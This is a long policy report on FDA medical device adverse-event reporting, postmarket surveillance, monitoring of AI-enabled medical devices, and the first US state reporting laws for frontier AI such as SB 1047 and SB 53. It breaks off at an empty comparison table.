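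In 2015 the FDA started a pilot program that accepted summary reports for the same lower-risk devices. Participants used the agency's normal electronic form, with a written account of the problem and a line for the number of events. They filed over 87 percent fewer reports, and the FDA concluded that the summaries preserved the essential information.

Summary reporting then became part of the user fee negotiations. The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2018 Through 2022* (2016), the letter that records the deal, committed the agency to goals it had agreed with industry. One was to let makers of certain device types report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The FDA would publish a list of eligible types after considering one that industry representatives proposed. Citeline's *MDR Reporting* contrasted this with the FDA's refusal to apply the narrower 2007 requirement.

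The FDA proposed the program in December 2017 and created it in August 2018 with *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018). More than 5,600 device types were eligible, including some of the riskiest, such as mechanical heart valves and leadless pacemakers.

The 2018 notice cites the fee letter and carries out its terms, so the fee agreement's influence is well documented. It is less clear who asked for what. The industry's proposed list would count as a written request, but the FDA's notices refer to it without reproducing it, so readers can't compare it with the final list. The FDA also had its own reasons to want fewer reports and had tested the idea before the agreement. Industry influence is most plausible in the choice of devices, because the 2007 law and the pilot left out high-risk devices and permanent implants, while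 the fee letter provided for them "as appropriate."

Patient groups had less chance to influence that choice. The FDA invited comments on which devices should be eligible but did not publish a draft list, and it turned down a request to publish one before the program began. Michael Carome of Public Citizen warned in February 2018 that summaries for moderate- and high-risk devices could obscure important information about individual malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive.

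### What the voluntary program allows

The FDA fixed the main faults of the old arrangement:

| | Alternative summary reporting | Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The company applied for an exemption | A company with an eligible device can simply start |
| Events | Known malfunctions and serious injuries | Malfunctions only |
| Written account | None for individual events | One in every summary |
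| Public access | None at first; quarterly totals from 2017 | The summaries are in MAUDE |

A company files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and problem. Suppose an infusion pump malfunctions 100 times in a quarter. Only the battery fails in 50 cases, only the alarm in 30, and both in 20. The company files three summaries, one for each group. Each summary starts with the number of events it covers, so readers can tell that a single summary represents 50 malfunctions.

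Deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports, and so do some malfunctions:

- A malfunction of a type that the company has never reported for that device.
- A malfunction that calls for urgent action to protect public health, and later ones like it until the FDA is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.
- A malfunction behind a recall that the company must report to the FDA, until the recall ends.
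- Any malfunction for which the FDA asks for individual reports, for example because of a public health problem.

Device types that have existed for less than two years are generally not eligible.

A company that learns of a malfunction on January 1 has until April 30 to include it in a summary, almost four months instead of the usual 30 days. For familiar problems, the FDA considers this delay less important than processing reports efficiently and seeing trends. Shuren also said that the program frees staff to concentrate on deaths and serious injuries.

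Commenters on the 2017 proposal won a few changes. The FDA had planned to require individual reports during every recall and for 90 days afterwards. After objections, it exempted the least serious recalls and dropped the 90-day requirement. It refused to let companies combine reports for a whole family of products, attach spreadsheets or take an extra 30 days. It also refused to apply the 2007 law to all lower-risk devices immediately. The commenters included companies, trade associations, professional societies and individual consumers. The notice does not name them, so the changes can't be traced to a particular association.

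### The rules since 2018

Trade associations tried again after the FDA published draft guidance in late 2022. Al-Faruque (2023) reported in *Industry asks FDA to clarify voluntary malfunction reporting program requirements* that MDMA wanted one summary per brand or model, covering all its problems. AdvaMed asked for spreadsheets, clearer criteria and a list of eligible devices on the FDA's website. The final guidance of August 2024 kept separate summaries for each brand, model and problem, according to the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. That page now links to a full list of eligible device types, as AdvaMed had asked. This request did not come only from industry, since Public Citizen had also wanted the FDA to publish the eligible types.

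It is hard to say how much work the program has saved. In 2017 the FDA expected only about 10 percent of malfunction reports to remain individual. Its estimates implied that manufacturers' initial reports would fall from about 857,000 a year to about 405,000. But the number of device records in MAUDE grew from 1.05 million for 2018 to 2.89 million for 2025. The increase doesn't show that the program failed, since there might have been even more reports without it. The FDA's page on the program gives no participation figures, but a researcher could work some of this out from the downloadable files, which have a field for the number of events in each summary. Counting only the reports would underestimate the number of malfunctions.

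Companies can still ask the FDA to exempt them from any or all of the reporting requirements, according to the FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices*. In April 2020, less than a year after closing the old program, the agency let Bayer file one form a month for potentially thousands of events involving Essure, a discontinued birth control implant. Bayer was finding these events in social media posts during litigation, according to Citeline's *Essure*. The FDA also continued to grant registry exemptions case by case and required public summary reports in return, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Highlights Exemptions for Real World Data-identified AEs*.

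Morgan Lewis expects the FDA's new platform for adverse event reports to cover device events back to 1986, while MAUDE covers only the last decade. However, the FDA did not list the alternative summary reporting files among the systems the platform would replace. In 2026 the reports in those files were still missing from MAUDE, and a surgeon who wanted the stapler reports from 2016 had to download that year's file separately.

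## 2012 to 2026: Tracking devices after sale

An adverse event report helps only if somebody notices the failure, connects it to the device and files on time. To depend less on this, the FDA can order studies, make manufacturers label devices so that they can be traced, and look for problems in health records. By late 2026 it had each of these tools in some form, but it still relied mainly on manufacturers to tell it what had gone wrong.

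### Studies that the FDA orders

The FDA can require a study in two ways. When it approves a high-risk device such as a heart valve, it can make a post-approval study a condition of approval. Under section 522 of the food and drug law, it can also order a surveillance study of certain higher-risk devices already on sale, including cleared ones. The manufacturer runs and pays for both kinds of study.

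Heneghan and colleagues found that most of the surgical mesh studies ordered in 2012 ended without an answer, because manufacturers withdrew the product or changed its intended use. Mesh was an unusually troubled product, so other ordered studies may be much more likely to produce answers. But any company with a weak product may find it cheaper to stop selling it than to study it.

Manufacturers also run studies without being ordered to. In *Post-market clinical research conducted by medical device manufacturers*, Ross, Blount and colleagues (2015) surveyed 47 makers of approved devices, and 22 replied. Thirteen said they always or regularly ran studies after approval, and one said it never did. The most common main reason for running studies was FDA requirements. Most of the studies were registries or followed a single group of patients without a comparison group, which makes it hard to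 tell whether the device caused a problem. Two of the 19 companies that ran studies had found a new safety concern in the previous three years.

The survey probably overstates the industry's diligence, because companies that do no research had less reason to reply. The answers about motives are more useful. Some companies worried that a study would make doctors think their device was still experimental, or would expose the company to lawsuits and criticism from competitors. The company that ran no studies said that a study might show a smaller benefit than the original trial, and that it preferred to spend the money on its next product. Companies would have these ordinary commercial reasons to avoid research even without any lobbying.

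### Device identifiers and the national evaluation system

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to create a system of unique device identifiers, and the FDA issued the main rule in 2013. The manufacturer labels the device with a code that identifies the model and often the batch or serial number. If a type of pacemaker lead starts to break, a hospital that has recorded the codes can look up which patients have it.

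Manufacturers pay for the labels, but the codes are of little use unless hospital staff scan them into patients' records. Insurance claims have also traditionally listed the operation but not the implant model. Lind found in 2017 that the FDA still had difficulty tracing devices, partly because of a lack of detailed identification. Much of this difficulty comes from hospital practice and billing systems, which device makers don't control.

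The identifiers were supposed to be part of a larger project. Ross and colleagues described an FDA plan to combine insurance claims, electronic medical records and patient registries so that the agency could monitor how devices performed without waiting for reports. With such data, a regulator could count how many patients received a particular hip implant and how many needed another operation, and then calculate a failure rate. Adverse event reports don't allow that calculation.

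This plan led to the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST), which assesses sources of health data and gives a "NEST Mark" to those that meet its standards. But its work is now closely tied to getting devices onto the market. The draft user fee agreement, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, would restrict fee money for real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as health records, "solely to advancement of premarket uses." For example, a company could use the data to support a new use for its heart valve, but the FDA could not spend the fees on searching the same data for valve failures.

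If NEST receives any of the fees, AdvaMed and MDMA would appoint at least four members of its governing board, and industry would hold at least a quarter of the seats. NEST would also have to plan to become financially independent by the end of the agreement in 2032. The data sources it develops could still be useful for safety work, but that work would need other funding.

### How late the reports are

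Manufacturers normally have 30 days after learning of an adverse event to report it to the FDA, but many reports arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. It compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

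| Time until the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were definitely late, or 16 percent of those with valid dates, including 1,004 reports of deaths. This is still a serious failure, especially since two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

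Late reporting was most common for the devices that can do the most harm. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those on Class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for Class I. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports.

The researchers couldn't tell why companies filed late or whether patients were hurt as a result. They also had to rely on the manufacturers' own dates, and a company can make a late report appear on time by misreporting when it learned of an event. But most reports arrived on time, so the deadline is achievable. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers wanted the FDA to send warning letters and follow them with enforcement, because companies may otherwise conclude that the agency tolerates late reports. Companies missed the existing deadline, so the delays didn't depend on a trade association winning a longer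 one.

### The Philips breathing machines

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because the noise-reducing foam inside them was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica later found that Philips had received thousands of complaints before the recall without notifying the FDA. Users reported respiratory illnesses, kidney and liver conditions, and cancer.

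The reporting rules make this kind of delay possible because complaints go to the company first. Suppose a customer finds black specks in the hose of a breathing machine but feels fine. An employee has to decide whether the specks are a malfunction that would be likely to cause a serious injury if it happened again. If the employee records them as a cleaning problem, the company sends no report, and another employee may do the same with the next complaint. Unless somebody reviews the complaints together, the company can collect thousands without treating any as urgent. A company that does see the pattern has a strong financial reason to keep investigating before it tells the regulator, since a report could lead to an expensive recall.

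The FDA can't easily tell an honest misjudgment from concealment without visiting the factory. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) describes a smaller case in which an FDA inspector visiting a factory discovered in 2023 that a blanket for warming hypothermia patients had overheated and burned people. The manufacturer had not reported the burns and lacked proper procedures for deciding which events to report. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company started a recall that December.

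After the Philips recall, many more people knew to look for problems with the machines. The FDA has received over 500 reports of deaths associated with them since 2021, too late for the reports to serve as a warning. These reports don't establish that the foam killed anyone, and publicity and lawsuits probably prompted some of them.

### What auditors found about recalls

Two senators asked GAO to investigate after the Philips recall. GAO analyzed 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers had identified the problem in 96 percent of them and the FDA in almost all the rest. The FDA ordered none of the recalls. It has used that power only four times since Congress granted it in 1990, most recently in 1992.

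The FDA's power to order a recall is slow to use. The agency must first order the company to stop distributing the device and warn its users, and then offer the company a hearing. Companies nearly always recall devices voluntarily before the FDA orders them to, but in a voluntary recall the agency can only recommend how the company should carry it out. In some cases, the agency wanted a manufacturer to contact patients, but the manufacturer thought telling their doctors was enough. The FDA can issue its own public warning, though two different messages about the same device may confuse people.

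GAO also found that FDA staff often did not review companies' progress reports or visit hospitals to see whether they had received the recall notice and acted on it, though they were supposed to do both. Of the recalls the FDA had formally closed, 74 percent were closed later than its goal of three months after the company said it had finished. The late closures are less alarming than the skipped checks, because the company may have fixed the device long before the FDA closed the recall, but without the checks the FDA has to take the company's word for it.

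FDA officials blamed the backlog on a shortage of staff. The office that handles recalls had begun to hire three people and had contracted for a fourth, but the federal hiring freeze of early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was canceled. AdvaMed and MDMA also complained to GAO that the FDA took too long to close recalls, so lobbying is a poor explanation for the backlog. Lobbying could matter more to whether the FDA gets power over voluntary recalls, but the agency had not asked Congress for that power or assessed whether it needed it. GAO recommended an assessment, and the Department of Health and Human Services said it would consider one.

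The FDA made one useful improvement in November 2024, when it began publishing early alerts about some potentially high-risk recalls before it had finished classifying them. In one case, the public heard about the problem three business days after the recall began.

### What the 2026 fee agreement pays for

Patient and consumer groups wanted device fees to pay for surveillance after sale, as drug fees do. The National Center for Health Research, which submitted comments with other groups that take no money from device companies, said the minutes of the FDA's talks with industry generally did not reflect this request. Such groups had made the same complaint about an earlier agreement. At a February 2026 consultation, they also raised concerns about the industry's influence on the agency's budget, according to FDA's *Stakeholder Consultation Meetings on MDUFA VI Reauthorization* (2026).

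The industry took nearly the opposite position. The industry association AdvaMed wrote in its *Annual Report* that it had told the FDA to put fee revenue toward hiring people to support reviews. Industry negotiators also asked how new data sources would support review before sale, according to meeting minutes (FDA, 2026). The draft agreement then limited the money for real-world evidence to supporting that review.

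This comes close to traced influence, but the agreement mostly preserves a restriction that has been in the law since 2002, so the result would probably have been similar without AdvaMed's request. The industry declined to offer more, and neither the FDA nor Congress has made it do so.

Staffing disclosure is a clearer case of industry influence. Industry asked the FDA to report staff numbers for each office of its device center, while the FDA preferred to give a single total. The draft agreement requires figures for each office twice a year, according to MedTech Dive. If Congress passes it, this will count as traced influence. It should also benefit the public, since patient groups had wanted more openness about staffing too, and the FDA had not given MedTech Dive a headcount even after a freedom of information request.

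The draft drops the hiring targets in the current agreement, although the center lost many people in 2025. Former leaders of the center told MedTech Dive that the remaining staff had large workloads and little support. Mark Leahey, MDMA's chief executive, said the number of staff working on device reviews had fallen when the industry had expected it to grow. In October 2026, the center's officials said they were focused on restaffing, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

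AdvaMed's annual report opens with a letter to members about its main work in 2025. The letter covers tariffs, FDA staffing, AI, Medicare payment and market access abroad, but not surveillance after sale. This omission suggests that members are unlikely to press for surveillance in a fee negotiation, though it doesn't mean AdvaMed opposes it.

The FDA must send Congress the final agreement by January 15, 2027. In November 2026 an FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

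### Do devices need different surveillance from drugs?

AdvaMed has long argued that device regulation differs from drug regulation. When drug recalls brought the FDA under public scrutiny, the association stressed "essential differences" between the two, according to The Gray Sheet's *AdvaMed Distances Devices From Proposed Postmarket Surveillance Reforms*.

Devices do differ from drugs in ways that complicate oversight after sale. FDA officials told GAO that device recalls are harder to oversee than drug recalls because devices vary so much and change so often. A faulty insulin pump may need new software or a new part, or the company may have to take it back. A surgeon's technique can also affect how well an implant works, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the implant is defective. Insurance claims for hip replacements may not show which artificial hip the patient received, whereas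 pharmacy claims identify the drug.

These are good reasons to use different methods for devices, but they don't justify spending less on surveillance. If manufacturers change a device every year or two, premarket evidence goes out of date faster than it would for a drug, so tracking the device after sale is more important. An implant is also harder to stop using than a pill. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, said at the August 2026 meeting on the fee agreement that the best real-world evidence comes after a device is on the market, according to MedTech Dive.

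The FDA's Sentinel system searches health data for safety problems with drugs, and the drug fee agreement includes commitments to develop it. The agency has proposed a new version that would also serve its device center, according to FDA minutes of a meeting on the drug fees. The FDA evidently thinks drugs and devices can share much of the infrastructure. For devices, though, the system will work well only if health records show which model each patient received.

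## 2018 to 2026: AI software regulated as a medical device

US law already treats some AI software as a medical device. The maker of software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, for example, needs the FDA's permission to sell it and has to report its failures afterwards. Different laws cover general-purpose models, but these devices are the most direct evidence of how well the device rules work for AI.

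The FDA authorized 27 AI-enabled devices in 2017, 65 in 2018 and 335 in 2025, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. By September 2026 the agency's list had 1,614 devices, three-quarters of them in radiology. None used generative AI, which writes text or creates images. The FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and doesn't consider it exhaustive, as MedTech Dive notes.

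Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 (96 percent) came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through de novo review and 21 through premarket approval. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports the same 510(k) share in a count that ends in 2025.

AI devices reach the market in much the same way as other devices, so that share doesn't reflect special leniency toward AI. There are 74 cleared AI devices for every approved one, while Dubin's team found 91 for every one among devices of all kinds from 2008 to 2017. The rules of 1976 and 1990 are enough to explain this pattern, without assuming any lobbying by AI companies.

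### Predicates without AI

A company that adds AI to a product can often compare it with a predicate that has none. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third of the devices originated from products without AI. In radiology, the task the AI performed often changed along the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

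The pattern continued in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found 141 different main predicates for the AI devices cleared in 2024. Fifty of these predicates were not on the FDA's AI list, though some may still have contained AI, since the list is incomplete.

*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* covers products for intensive care. Most of the cleared products differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a better algorithm or an added source of data. But three had predicates intended for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. Good results at finding one condition on one kind of scan are weak evidence of how well software will find another condition.

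The predicates are also young. Half of those cited in 2024 had been on the market for 2.2 years or less. In 2018 the FDA proposed pushing companies toward more modern predicates. AI companies already use them, but a two-year-old predicate has a short safety record.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the new devices work. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 included both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Only 26 included the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. The FDA may have seen more data than the summaries included.

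### Recalls of AI devices

AI devices seem to be recalled about as often as other cleared devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3 percent) had recalls. It estimated that 8.2 percent of AI devices would be recalled within five years, close to the 7.4 percent that Maisel found for devices cleared from 2003 to 2009.

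Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for AI devices, and 43 percent happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for cleared devices in general. That figure is partly inflated because most AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But the five-year estimate, which adjusts for the devices' ages, still puts about two-fifths of first recalls in the first year.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This suggests that testing before sale would catch some faults, but a later study found weaker evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 2.6 percent for devices with a clinical study and 7.8 percent for those without one. After adjusting for other characteristics,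 the researchers estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the risk of recall by 39 percent, but the plausible range was from a 16 percent reduction to a 3.5-fold increase.

Many of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. In Ren's data, companies recalled 12.1 percent of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of the standalone software. Muehlematter and colleagues also thought only a few of the recalls they examined might have affected the AI components. Standalone software may be safer, but its makers can also fix faults with ordinary updates that nobody labels recalls, and Lee's study would not have counted those.

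### Why software problems seldom become reports

The duty to report dangerous malfunctions works for a pump that stops, but less well for software that gives a healthy patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that one such case can't show a malfunction, because the software also gave the patient a 20 percent chance of being healthy. If 100 patients are each given an 80 percent chance and only 30 are sick, something is probably wrong. But seeing this requires looking at all 100 results, and an adverse event report normally describes one event.

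Babic and colleagues describe several problems of this kind:

| Problem | Example | Why it seldom leads to a report |
|---|---|---|
| The link between patients' characteristics and their health changes (concept drift) | A hospital in California uses a tool developed for New York, where different chronic conditions are common | No single result looks like a malfunction |
| The mix of patients changes (covariate shift) | A company develops a diabetes device with obese younger men, and older men who are not obese use it | Accuracy can fall gradually |
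| Similar patients get different results | A skin cancer program more often mistakes harmless moles for cancer in paler patients | Someone has to compare patients to notice |
| The software doesn't help | Emergency doctors find a triage tool useless and ignore it | Doctors don't normally think of poor usability as a malfunction |

The last problem may be the hardest to detect, because the doctors have no reason to complain to the manufacturer and hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. If the FDA receives no reports about a tool, it may be because the tool works well or because everyone has stopped using it.

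### What the MAUDE records contain

Babic and colleagues also examined the reports that the FDA did receive. Their final dataset covers 943 adverse event reports and 823 of the roughly 950 AI devices that the agency had authorized by August 2024. The 823 devices were authorized from 2010 to 2023. For comparison, MAUDE has more than a million device records for 2018 alone.

Two product types, a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63 percent of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. In their table, the four product types with the most reports add up to 82 percent of the total, so their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent can't be right.

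About 91 percent of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for devices without AI. There were 84 injuries and two deaths, and the categories were often misleading:

- Both death reports concerned users of the Dario glucose monitor. In one case the family later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other there was no sign that the device was involved.
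- HeartFlow reported an injury after its heart analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The company's investigation blamed a human analyst, not the software.
- Many of the Dario malfunctions were user errors. One person had used an expired cartridge of test strips.
- A hospital monitoring platform, WAVE, had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient suffered serious harm, so these were near misses.

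Anyone who ranked these products by number of reports would put WAVE near the bottom, although an alert that never arrives could kill someone.

The reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, compared with 10 percent of reports on all devices. The date was missing from 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for all devices, and the reporter's occupation from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent. Location matters more for AI than for most devices because the same software can do well in one hospital and badly in another.

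Reports about standalone software are especially rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 among the 5.1 million medical device reports from 2015 to 2019.

Congress and the FDA designed the reporting system for physical products and individual injuries decades before most of these devices existed, so the AI companies did not need to lobby for any of this.

### Updating software within agreed limits

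An AI company may want to retrain its software several times a year. Normally it has to judge each time whether the change needs a new clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned types of update along with the original application, and the company can then make those updates without submitting another application.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version catches at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The company can send a version that passes straight to hospitals. If it also wants the software to detect tumors, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

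Such a plan is stricter than the usual system in one respect, because the FDA sees the test before the company makes the change. But the FDA then doesn't review each new version, so a weak test in the plan could let through a series of bad updates.

Few companies used the plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 authorizations from 2024 (17 percent) and suggested that manufacturers were still unsure how to apply them. Some companies may also have planned no updates.

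The plans can't solve drift by themselves, because they cover only changes that the manufacturer makes to its software. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients, the software can become less accurate even if no one changes it.

### The 2025 request for comment

In fall 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments." It asked what companies and hospitals measured, where they got the data and what they did when performance fell. It stressed that it was not proposing a policy change.

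The FDA received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed argued that the agency should rely on its existing rules, especially those on quality systems. These are the internal procedures that manufacturers must have for designing products, handling complaints and correcting faults. AdvaMed warned that duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements could harm both safety and innovation. MDMA and the device maker Olympus took similar positions, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Olympus added that manufacturers already collect data such as device logs.

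The associations had a reasonable case against a single monitoring rule for every product. A program that sharpens X-ray images doesn't need the same monitoring as one that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first. The existing rules also require companies to seek feedback, not just wait for complaints. But a company that handles complaints well can still miss a gradual loss of accuracy that nobody complains about. RAPS notes that complaint handling and feedback were among the most common problems FDA inspectors found under the new quality system rules.

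MDMA's other argument was weaker. It said that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after sale, may carry less risk and not need postmarket monitoring. A locked model avoids the risk of a bad automatic update, but it can't adapt when the patients it is used on change.

In its letter, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) pointed out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI. It suggested adding fields for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between the patients in the training data and those the software now serves. It also suggested requiring manufacturers to retest their devices periodically or monitor them continuously, depending on the risk.

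Hospitals have their own interest in this, since they may have to monitor the software themselves if manufacturers don't. The association said some rural hospitals lack the staff to do so. It also wanted any monitoring standards to exclude clinical decision support and administrative tools. It proposed letting companies with detailed monitoring plans get more uses cleared in fewer 510(k) applications.

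In their comments, patients emphasized harms that rarely appear in traditional reports. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, mentioned extra visits and tests, and the distress patients feel when a machine contradicts them about their own bodies.

Researchers have proposed several other approaches:

- Babic and colleagues would have manufacturers report every quarter on major changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. They also suggest independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report, and labels that show which patients the company tested the software on.
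- Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.
- Ren and colleagues want to combine data from several countries. They matched the US devices with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both those notices and MAUDE. This is promising, but manufacturers issue the notices when they correct a fault, so a notice may be part of the same response as the recall, not an early warning of it.

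Quarterly reports would address drift most directly, but only if the manufacturer knows how its software is performing in hospitals. An expiring clearance would give the manufacturer a strong reason to collect that information.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA continued to seek input in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after sale among other topics (FDA (2026)). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's basic idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but asks for refinements.

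Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency also put AI on its list of guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. It had issued draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, and AdvaMed and MDMA had both asked for a comprehensive revision, according to RAPS.

None of these steps changes what a manufacturer has to monitor or report, so AdvaMed has so far gotten the result it wanted. This doesn't count as traced influence, because no rule changed and the FDA had said it wasn't proposing new policy before AdvaMed replied.

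In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. It had already begun recruiting hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Recruitment will continue until March 2027, and the project will analyze at least 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026).

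This kind of shared monitoring could detect a fall in accuracy that no single hospital would notice. But if the 12 months start only after recruitment ends, the full results won't arrive before spring 2028. The hospitals that sign up may also have the most staff and the best data. Software may fail unnoticed for longest in small rural hospitals that can't spare anyone to take part.

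## 2023 to 2026: The first reporting laws for frontier AI

In 2023 a company could release a new general-purpose AI model in the United States without a regulator's permission. Some researchers and executives wanted to change this, and many of them cited the FDA as an example. In Senate subcommittee testimony that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits.

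The first state laws ended up much lighter. They require developers to publish their safety practices and report certain incidents, but not to get approval before selling a model.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, proposed rules for general-purpose AI models based on the regulation of Class III medical devices. A regulator would approve each model before release, in a process that included third-party audits. After release, developers and the companies that build on their models would disclose incidents, including near misses. Regulators could make them restrict or withdraw a harmful model.

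This was the most demanding part of device regulation, and few devices go through it. The institute also warned about 510(k) clearance, where "predicate creep" can take devices far from the use the FDA originally approved. But the institute overstated oversight after sale. It described the FDA as monitoring medical software continuously, when the agency mostly depends on manufacturers to report failures.

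The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew on drug regulation instead and took no position on whether the country needed a new agency. Its main lesson was that the FDA has the most power over a company before the product is approved for sale, and much less once it is on the market. Approval also forces companies to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. But AI Now doubted that requiring approval before sale would work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It expected the approach to work better for particular applications.

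The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended mandatory industry fees to help keep the regulator independent, while AI Now warned that such fees give companies leverage over it. Medical device fees paid for reviewers but did little for postmarket surveillance. A fee law for AI could avoid that problem by letting the regulator spend the money on investigating incidents.

By July 2024, AI Now considered approval before release "a distant prospect."

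### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, came closest to an approval system. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to:

- adopt safety protocols before training, including the ability to shut the model down;
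- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm;
- keep any model with an unreasonable risk off the market;
- hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.

A new state board would have written guidance and audit standards, but the developer would have judged whether its own model was safe enough to release, much as a device maker judges whether it must report a malfunction.

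Trade associations objected from the start. In April 2024, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's incident reporting rules unreasonable and argued that liability should fall on the user who intended harm. In a coalition letter, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, preferred to leave the matter to the federal government. In August, another coalition letter, published by CCIA (2024), an association of computer and communications companies, complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns and argued that judging models by computing power and cost would miss dangerous models that were cheaper to build. The next month, CalChamber and its allies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

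Newsom vetoed the bill. One of his main reasons, which resembled the August letter, was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The opponents had asked in writing for a veto, but it doesn't pass the test for traced influence because a veto leaves the rules as they were. Newsom still saw a problem to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe."

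He then asked a group of experts for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, independent evaluation and an adverse event reporting system. Developers would have to report incidents and users could report them voluntarily, as manufacturers and patients do for medical devices. The experts pointed to other fields where governments collect reports of equipment malfunctions and near misses.

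### How SB 53 changed in the summer of 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and focused on disclosure. In July 2025 the Assembly committee made the bill stricter, according to its analysis that month. The committee added annual audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

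On September 5 the bill became much weaker. The committee's September analysis lists 13 changes that narrowed it "to address opposition concerns." This evidence is unusually direct, because for most device laws one has to infer why lawmakers changed the text.

The July analysis also reproduces a detailed letter from CalChamber and other technology associations, so anyone can compare their requests with the final text:

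| Request in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
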